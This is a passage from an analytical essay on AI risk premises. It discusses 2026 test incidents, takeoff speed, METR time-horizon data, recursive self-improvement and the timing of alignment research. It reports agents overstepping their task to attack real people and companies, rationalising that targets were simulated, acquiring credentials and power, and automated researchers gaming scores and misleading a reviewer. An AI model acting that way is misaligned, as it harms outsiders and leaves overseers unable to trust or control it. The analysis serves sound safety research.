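The same agent can show both reward hacking and instrumental convergence. It may want a passing score and acquire passwords, accounts and computing power because they help it get one. The incidents therefore give some support to what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, since agents with very modest aims did acquire power that helped them achieve those aims. But the support is weaker than it looks, because a break-in requires access. Agents that gathered passwords while doing chemistry or bookkeeping would be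 better evidence that systems with many different goals seek power. Nothing in the incidents suggests that an agent wanted to disempower people permanently.

Alternatively, the agents may have thought the situation was fictional. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the internet and the people on it were simulated. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but changed its mind after more experiments, in which it restarted the model partway through the incident and edited the evidence. When it was clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

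AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. Honest confusion would probably produce some mistakes of both kinds.

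However, AISI carried out these experiments in simulated copies of the original test, so a model that concluded that its victims were not real was, in a sense, correct. It might have based this conclusion on signs the researchers missed. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model mentions that it may be in a simulation. This seems right for a model whose reasoning adapts to justify what it would do anyway, because the same reasoning could also excuse a real attack.

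Other models responded to the facts more readily. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal Anthropic model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most replays.

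Unclear instructions played some part. AISI says that it hadn't told the agents to keep away from outsiders, and that a faulty prompt in some runs led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. OpenAI also notes that the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison holds the testers responsible. He says that AISI itself accidentally attacked other companies, using models with their safety filters off.

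Better instructions would probably have prevented some of the incidents, but not all. Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had explicitly limited it to a list of local systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules.

Switching off the classifiers lets testers see what a model attempts when nothing stops it, which is what the behaviour claim is about. It also makes the tests overstate what the public would encounter. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

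### Whether overstepping rises with ability

If capable systems tend to seek power, more capable ones might do so more often. In AISI's September test, the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra on the same task, which seems to show this. Astra is also much better than Sol at breaking into networks. In a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

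But the September figures count completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models are equally willing, and each attempts an attack in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the other in 75%, they will complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs, which is close to the figures for Sol and Astra. AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate overall, so skill may not explain the whole difference, but we can't tell how much it explains from completed attacks alone.

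OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests show that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in ordinary office and browsing work. In the system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI adds that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says the launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut these claims. The system card does, however, describe simulated attacks like those AISI found. OpenAI's results and AISI's could both be right, because a model might behave better at everyday work and worse when its task is to attack something.

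Anthropic's models do not show a simple trend either. In a simulated copy of the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from one point, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of runs and three other models in 0% to 13%. The replay started from a point in Mythos 5's own record, and continuing from those choices may come more naturally to Mythos 5 than to the other models.

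AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behave better because their training improved or because they realise someone is testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found that Mythos 5 bent its reasoning to suit its plans more often than less capable Anthropic models did. But these models also differ in their training, so we can't attribute the difference to ability alone.

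Greater ability could even reduce overstepping, because a better agent gets stuck less often. Suppose an agent breaks the rules half the time when it can't find a legitimate solution. If it gets stuck in 60% of runs, it will break the rules in 30% of all runs. A stronger agent with the same tendency might get stuck in 10% of runs and break the rules in 5%. This advantage disappears on tasks that no agent can solve.

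A fair comparison would therefore keep the task, instructions, tools and safeguards the same, include both solvable and impossible versions of the task, and count attempts as well as completed attacks. Researchers could vary ability without changing what the model has learned to value by running one model with different amounts of thinking time. If attempts on the impossible version rose with thinking time, that would suggest that ability itself makes overstepping more likely.

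Even that would not show whether the agent wanted power or only wanted to finish the task. To find out, researchers could offer the agent two equally easy ways to get the flag, one of which also gives it lasting control of other computers. An agent that cares only about the flag should have no preference between them, and should give up the extra access when asked. If more capable agents more often chose the option that gives control, and tried to keep that control after finishing, that would be much stronger evidence for the behaviour claim than any of the 2026 incidents.

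## How quickly a system could become powerful

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into a company's computers, but OpenAI could still switch them off. Premise 5 is about how long it might take to get from agents like these to a system that nobody can stop. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff". They disagree about how fast it will be, partly because they mean different things by its speed.

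AI systems' measured ability (what they can do on tests) and their real-world influence (how much they change the economy, science and politics) may grow at different rates. Test scores could double every few months while companies and governments barely changed how they worked. AI could also transform the economy over decades without any system becoming able to defeat a country. Premise 5 depends most on the time between the arrival of a system that is useful at science and the arrival of one that could overpower its opponents.

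### Bensinger's case for a short interval

Bensinger calls his version of the premise "High Early Capabilities", where "early" means within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he predicts that developers will scale early STEM-level AGI until it understands its situation and could kill everyone if it wanted to. He allows that a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination could prevent this.

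The premise is that some early developers will be able to build such a system, many others will soon be able to as well, and at least one of them will build one. Bensinger bases the claims about other developers on how AI has spread so far. Other groups took less than ten years to match GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly. That is reasonable evidence, although no government has yet tried hard to stop the spread.

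The claim that anyone could build such a system so early has less direct support. It relies largely on the view that thinking is the bottleneck in technology, so the doubts about slow experiments apply to it too. Bensinger accepts that the claim would be wrong if early systems weren't clever enough to find a way to take over, or if no such way existed.

Many STEM-level systems might exist before any of them could overpower humanity. Karnofsky simply assumed that such systems would work together against people. Bensinger argues that systems that didn't value human survival would gain nothing by stopping one that attacked humanity, and he expects them to cooperate if none could succeed alone. His argument holds only if alignment has failed in nearly all the systems.

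### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a sudden change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build a system that generalizes far beyond its training. The system would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats.

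Soares expects the system's good behaviour to fail at the same time. In one example, developers train an AI system in video games and teach it to let certain characters remove it from play. This works well in the games, but Soares expects the system to start resisting shutdown once it understands the wider world.

His explanation is that many different tasks require the same accurate thinking, so training keeps pushing a system towards general ability, but nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards what its developers want. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish to spread their genes. People kept these desires after they became clever enough to understand evolution, and they use condoms to have sex without having children.

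The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI system to redesign itself. Soares points out that people can't rewrite their own brains, yet they far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight.

The comparison with evolution is limited, because developers can inspect a system and change its training when something goes wrong. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than ability. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems, but its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic. Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't specify those levels.

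What a system can achieve could change suddenly even if its test scores improve steadily. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one project in 38,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of projects, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Each improvement cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, but the first takes the system from almost always failing to often succeeding. In practice a system can notice and repair many of its mistakes, which makes the change more gradual.

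### Weaker systems first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that takeoff will probably be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. He thinks even that system would radically transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the better one. The better system would then face opponents who already had AI nearly as good.

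Christiano responds to the comparison with other animals by arguing that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so large gains were available when it began to favour related abilities in our ancestors. Because developers already try to make each AI system as useful as they can, they are less likely to miss such large gains.

Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than the world economy has ever grown, and Christiano expects it to last only a few years. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano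 On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

By late 2026, weaker systems had clearly come first, as Christiano expected, and were doing valuable mathematics and programming long before any could overpower a country. But they hadn't transformed the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Christiano could still be right if the transformation comes next. However, economic output may give little warning of a powerful system, because a developer can have a much better system in its laboratory before customers have learned to use the old one.

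### What the measurements show

METR measures ability with time horizons. It finds out how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this figure rises from less than 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates aren't exact. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and METR reported in a post on modelling assumptions (March 2026) that fixing a mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

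The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

If the trend continues, the time it takes to reach a longer horizon is

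time = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven in total.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

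The four-month doubling time is the rough figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and seven months is METR's figure for the whole period since 2019. The real times could be shorter because 16 hours is a lower bound. If the horizon was already 32 hours in May, every time in the table would be shorter by one doubling period.

However, increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may be a one-time gain from models passing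 through this easier range.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January results, gives another reason to expect slower growth. Developers have rapidly increased the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep multiplying that share once it is large. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, looks steadier. The best public score began rising faster in early 2024 and has since risen by about 14 points a year without clearly speeding up again. A steady rise in the index can still mean rapid exponential growth in the length of tasks models complete, because a point doesn't stand for a fixed number of hours.

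In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

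### Why a time horizon is not a threshold for power

A model with a time horizon of a month may not be able to do everything a person can do in a month. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. METR compares its results with what a new employee or contractor could do, because the people and models it tests know little about the project beforehand. Someone who has worked on a project for years might do the same task far faster.

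Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. According to a METR note on their limits (January 2026), they are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A system's worst skill may limit its ability to run a factory, however long its horizon for programming.

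Practical work inside companies seems to lag behind the tests too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than projected from METR's chart. Naam thinks the charts mislead because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. His evidence covers only a few months, but it comes from the kind of research that could let AI improve itself.

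A short time horizon doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless, either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could divide them up. Similarly, many copies of a system that can't do long tasks might be able to complete a large project if it divides neatly into short pieces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, and nobody could have judged what the group could do from one agent's time horizon.

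Whether a system can overpower its opponents also depends on the opponents, so no test of the model alone can determine it. A model that finds security flaws in an hour gives an attacker a lot of power if nobody else has it, and much less if every software company used it first.

### AI that improves AI

All these projections assume that the pace of progress stays constant. It might increase if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says its staff once wrote all their code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files.

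Cunningham and colleagues describe when a loop in which AI systems improve AI software would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computers. Each improvement makes the next system a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea, and new ideas tend to get harder to find. Progress speeds up if the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

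They express this as a product of three quantities:

r × e × c > 1

Here, r is how much software improves when research effort grows, e is how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and c is how much more capable AI gets when its software improves. Better software means developers need less computing to train a system of a given ability.

In recent years, software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled annually, so r is about 1. On Epoch's index, c is about 6.5, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to keep software improving at the same rate, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort for each point.

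Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI didn't clearly make engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to that rate. At 9% a point, seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9, less than the 3 needed. Even 9% is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and their labour is only part of what research requires. But the effect of each point has been growing, and two of the researchers say in a METR note on the paper (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

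Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the same loop in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite its work as evidence that past software progress wouldn't have sustained an acceleration without another feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress speeds up and then stalls, because several things could limit an acceleration. AI researchers need computers for experiments, and by an estimate in their paper, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Some kinds of software can also improve only so far. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however intelligent the AI improving it. AI might also improve only part of the research process, and by Amdahl's law the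 remaining steps would then limit the gain.

They also distinguish the narrow ability that helps to improve AI software from the broad ability that matters to the rest of the economy. Results are easy to check in program optimization and in many kinds of mathematics and coding, so AI could improve quickly in these areas while improving slowly at running a hospital or planning a military campaign. Narrow progress might lead to broader ability, for instance if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new skills from very little data.

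More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more computers and data. This loop could relieve some of the shortages, but more slowly, because companies have to build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

METR has tested AI on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. As The Decoder reports, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours. METR gave six AI models the optimized program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easiest improvements were gone. Developers face the same difficulty with their own software, so this is some evidence that diminishing returns matter.

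### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence about the feedback loop comes from inside the companies. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Two months later METR published the results of its own investigation at Anthropic, for which it had 11 weeks of access to internal data, unreleased models and staff.

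According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks showed improvement 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

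These findings are closer to Anthropic's than they look. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the September system card already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also notes that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, which helps explain why it doesn't show in Epoch's index of public models.

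There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that it could help other developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The earlier period used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this either.

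Even so, the result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware with better software, would triple by 2029, while expert forecasters gave 8%. METR's later finding concerns one company and a different measure, but it makes those forecasts look low.

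A one-time doubling of speed is very different from self-sustaining acceleration. At twice the old pace, ten years of progress take five years. If each year's worth of progress instead took half as long as the one before, the first would take a year, the second six months and the third three months, and all ten would take just under two years. If each took 10% longer than the one before, all ten would take about 16 years. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but there isn't yet enough data to say which of these patterns its progress will follow.

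### How a lead could become an advantage

When progress is faster, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the time horizon of its best system doubles every four months, that horizon is about 2.8 times as long as the rival's. If it doubles every month, it is 64 times as long. The slightly worse systems Christiano describes would still exist, but they might no longer be close enough in capability to resist the best one.

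The six-month lead might not last, since rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or steal its model. If they used their own AI to catch up, faster progress could shorten the lead instead of magnifying it. Bensinger expects AI technology to spread within months or years. This makes one developer's permanent dominance less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to build something dangerous.

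Conflict also requires more than a lead in software. A system whose ability had grown 64-fold on tests would start with the same factories, soldiers and electricity as before. It could use hacking or persuasion almost immediately, but it would have to test and produce new weapons before using them. The system would therefore go from useful to overpowering fastest if software alone were enough to defeat the opposition, and much more slowly if it first had to build an army.

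## When alignment work has to be done

Whether developers can leave alignment until they have a dangerous system depends on how long the alignment research takes and how much time passes between the first AI system that is useful at science and the first that could overpower its opponents. If the research takes eight years and the interval lasts three, the research has to start at least five years before the useful system exists. If the interval lasts ten years, the research can wait until that system exists. Nobody knows either number, so much of the debate is about which kinds of work benefit from waiting and which can't be hurried later.

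### Why the methods may have to come first

Engineers usually learn from failure. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers change the design. This works because a crash leaves the rest of the industry free to try again. A powerful AI system with a bad goal might prevent its developers from changing it, and then there would be no second attempt. The alignment method would therefore have to work the first time anyone used it on a system that powerful.

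If a method has a 50% chance of working each time, developers who get three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of at least one success, while developers who get a single attempt have a 50% chance. To do as well with one attempt, they would have to find out beforehand, from weaker systems or theory, what they would otherwise have learned from the failures.

This argument assumes that weaker systems don't fail in the same ways as powerful ones. OpenAI never lost the ability to switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so people could study what went wrong. If powerful systems fail in similar ways on a larger scale, developers will have had plenty of practice. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which good behaviour breaks down only when a system gains new abilities, so developers won't have had that practice. The incidents so far can't settle this because none involved a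 system with those abilities.

### What later researchers will know

Alignment research gets easier as the AI systems it needs to study get closer to being built. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive much. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

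A reader of Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. People can't make sense of the visual patterns that small networks learn to detect when trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they can make sense of most of the patterns that large networks learn from photographs. Researchers who had only the small networks might have concluded that nobody could ever interpret neural networks.

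Later researchers may also have AI to help them. Another reader of the post describes an "alignment escape velocity", at which alignment methods good enough for today's systems let people use those systems to work out methods for the next ones. This works only if the methods stay ahead of the systems. The reader thinks that, in practice, developers would probably have to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

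All this depends on having informative systems for long enough before the dangerous ones arrive. One reader guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having a strongly superhuman system might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. Another replied that the superhuman system will probably come before the understanding. People might get one from a program that imitates evolution and have no idea what it was made of.

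### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on when effort counts most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then discover that another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. That person could have achieved more by starting later with better information.

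Ord gives four reasons for working early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner wastes less effort. Training is worth more at the start of a career than at the end. Some work increases the labour available later, and Ord thinks an hour spent early on building a movement could well yield a hundred hours. The last reason is serial depth, where a project consists of stages that people must finish in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. He is least certain about this reason, and examples from business suggest it would matter over a couple of years at most.

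Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their own abilities and recruiting others, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He thought it quite plausible that doing such research then was less than a tenth as valuable as doing it later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or brought academics into the field.

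That advice assumed that human-level AI was a long way off. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The decade he had in mind is now over, and AI systems are already solving research problems in mathematics. By his reasoning, this favours direct research today, because researchers can see the problem more clearly and recruitment has less time to produce results.

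Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that people should give extra weight to scenarios in which the danger comes early, because only people already working can address an early danger, while those who haven't started their careers yet can also work on a late one. His 2015 paper *Allocating risk mitigation across time* compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away ("later").

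He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one more researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. His first model is

V(soon)/V(later) = p × n × r

Here V is the value of a little extra work, p is how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one, n compares how well people can tell today what would be useful in each, and r is how many times as much work the later problem will receive in total. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues, and the medians were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

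The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger now stays 1% larger for good. The date then no longer matters, but the amount of work each problem has already received does. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a median estimate that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the sooner one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on this model extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the sooner one.

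Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and drew only the weak conclusion that the soon scenario deserved more attention. The inputs were very uncertain. Varying only r across its estimated range, from 1.4 to 30, changes the first model's result from about 0.5 to about 10. His "soon" period runs to 2035, and that scenario now looks much more likely than it did in 2015. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, and both results would support preparing for AI that comes soon.

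His reasoning also applies to takeoff speed. If dangerous systems arrive soon after useful ones, fewer people will get to work on the problem in between. An hour spent preparing for a fast takeoff may therefore be worth more than an hour spent preparing for a slow one, even if a fast takeoff is less likely.

### Work that more researchers can't speed up

Ord was unsure how much serial depth mattered, but Soares puts it at the centre of his argument. In his note on differential technological development, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years of sequential work, however many researchers join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it two years closer makes success impossible, even if doing so gets all 900 person-years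 of divisible work done.

He uses the example against researchers who say that their work advances AI capabilities but advances alignment more. They may be adding to the work that many people can share while using up the years needed for work that must be done in sequence. He considers observing how AI systems behave the easiest work to share, since many people can do it at once. Theory is harder to share because researchers may first need the right concepts. In the worst case, he says, a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone sees how to replace it.

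The note's numbers are invented. One reader questioned whether alignment is like this, since the note's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up their work, as they do when technology advances quickly in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to do it. Another reader noted that putting sequential work first is less useful if nobody can tell in advance which work is sequential.

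AI assistance makes the distinction more important. Take ten years of research, of which 40% is unavoidably sequential, and suppose AI makes the rest 20 times as fast. The total is

4 + 6/20 = 4.3 years

Making the shared part infinitely fast would save less than four more months. Halving the sequential part would save two years.

Extra copies of an AI system can't shorten a sequence, but a system that thinks faster than people might. Some of Soares's reasons for expecting long sequences also depend on facts about people, such as the decades it takes to replace a human generation. A developer can train a new model in months. Long experiments would still take just as long, as would any step at which people insist on understanding the result before going on.

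Sharing work is also a skill. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Teams of AI agents are one such means, and as they improve, a project can use more computing at once.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

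The best test so far of whether AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that other researchers already had ways to measure, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, they had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and got a score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

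The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that did very well on two benchmarks but made no improvement on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

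The agents found improvements for all ten failures. The leading methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Coordination seems to have helped, which is consistent with Epoch AI's proposal. Agents working on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed 23% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't, though each figure comes from a single run.

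In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never got to test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best score favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would typically be about eight points too high. Luck of that size wouldn't explain the gap on deception, but being able to test and revise ideas might. The researchers conclude that people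 should choose or build the tests, let the agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

In a test closer to what a developer would need, they had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours trying to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best solution scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work. But the two models are only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, so the result is weak evidence about whether people could use a model to align a far more capable one.

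A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. No cheating method became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases.

### From known failures to unknown ones

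Premise 5 is mostly about failures that first appear in powerful systems. An agent that improves a method by watching its score has no score to watch when nobody has built a test. Chen and colleagues list this problem first among the ways their approach could go wrong.

Their hidden benchmarks don't fill the gap, because each one tests the same failure in a new setting. For power-seeking, the hidden test was more games from a collection of text adventures that the agents had already used for practice. A small model that behaves better in unfamiliar games has learned something general, but it is very different from an agent with internet access that is trying to get a phone number. A better test would have the agents fix nine failures and then measure the tenth, which they had never heard of. If the tenth also improved, that would be some evidence that the methods change a model's character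 rather than just remove particular faults.

Slow feedback is another difficulty. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training developers use to make models better at science.

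So automated research helps with the shared part of the work, mainly the portion that people already know how to measure. Most of the sequential work may lie in finding out what to measure.

### Slowing capability to gain time

Developers can also gain time by delaying the dangerous system. When work has to be done in sequence, no number of additional researchers can substitute for an extra year. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers.

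His September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants more time for testing and interpretability.

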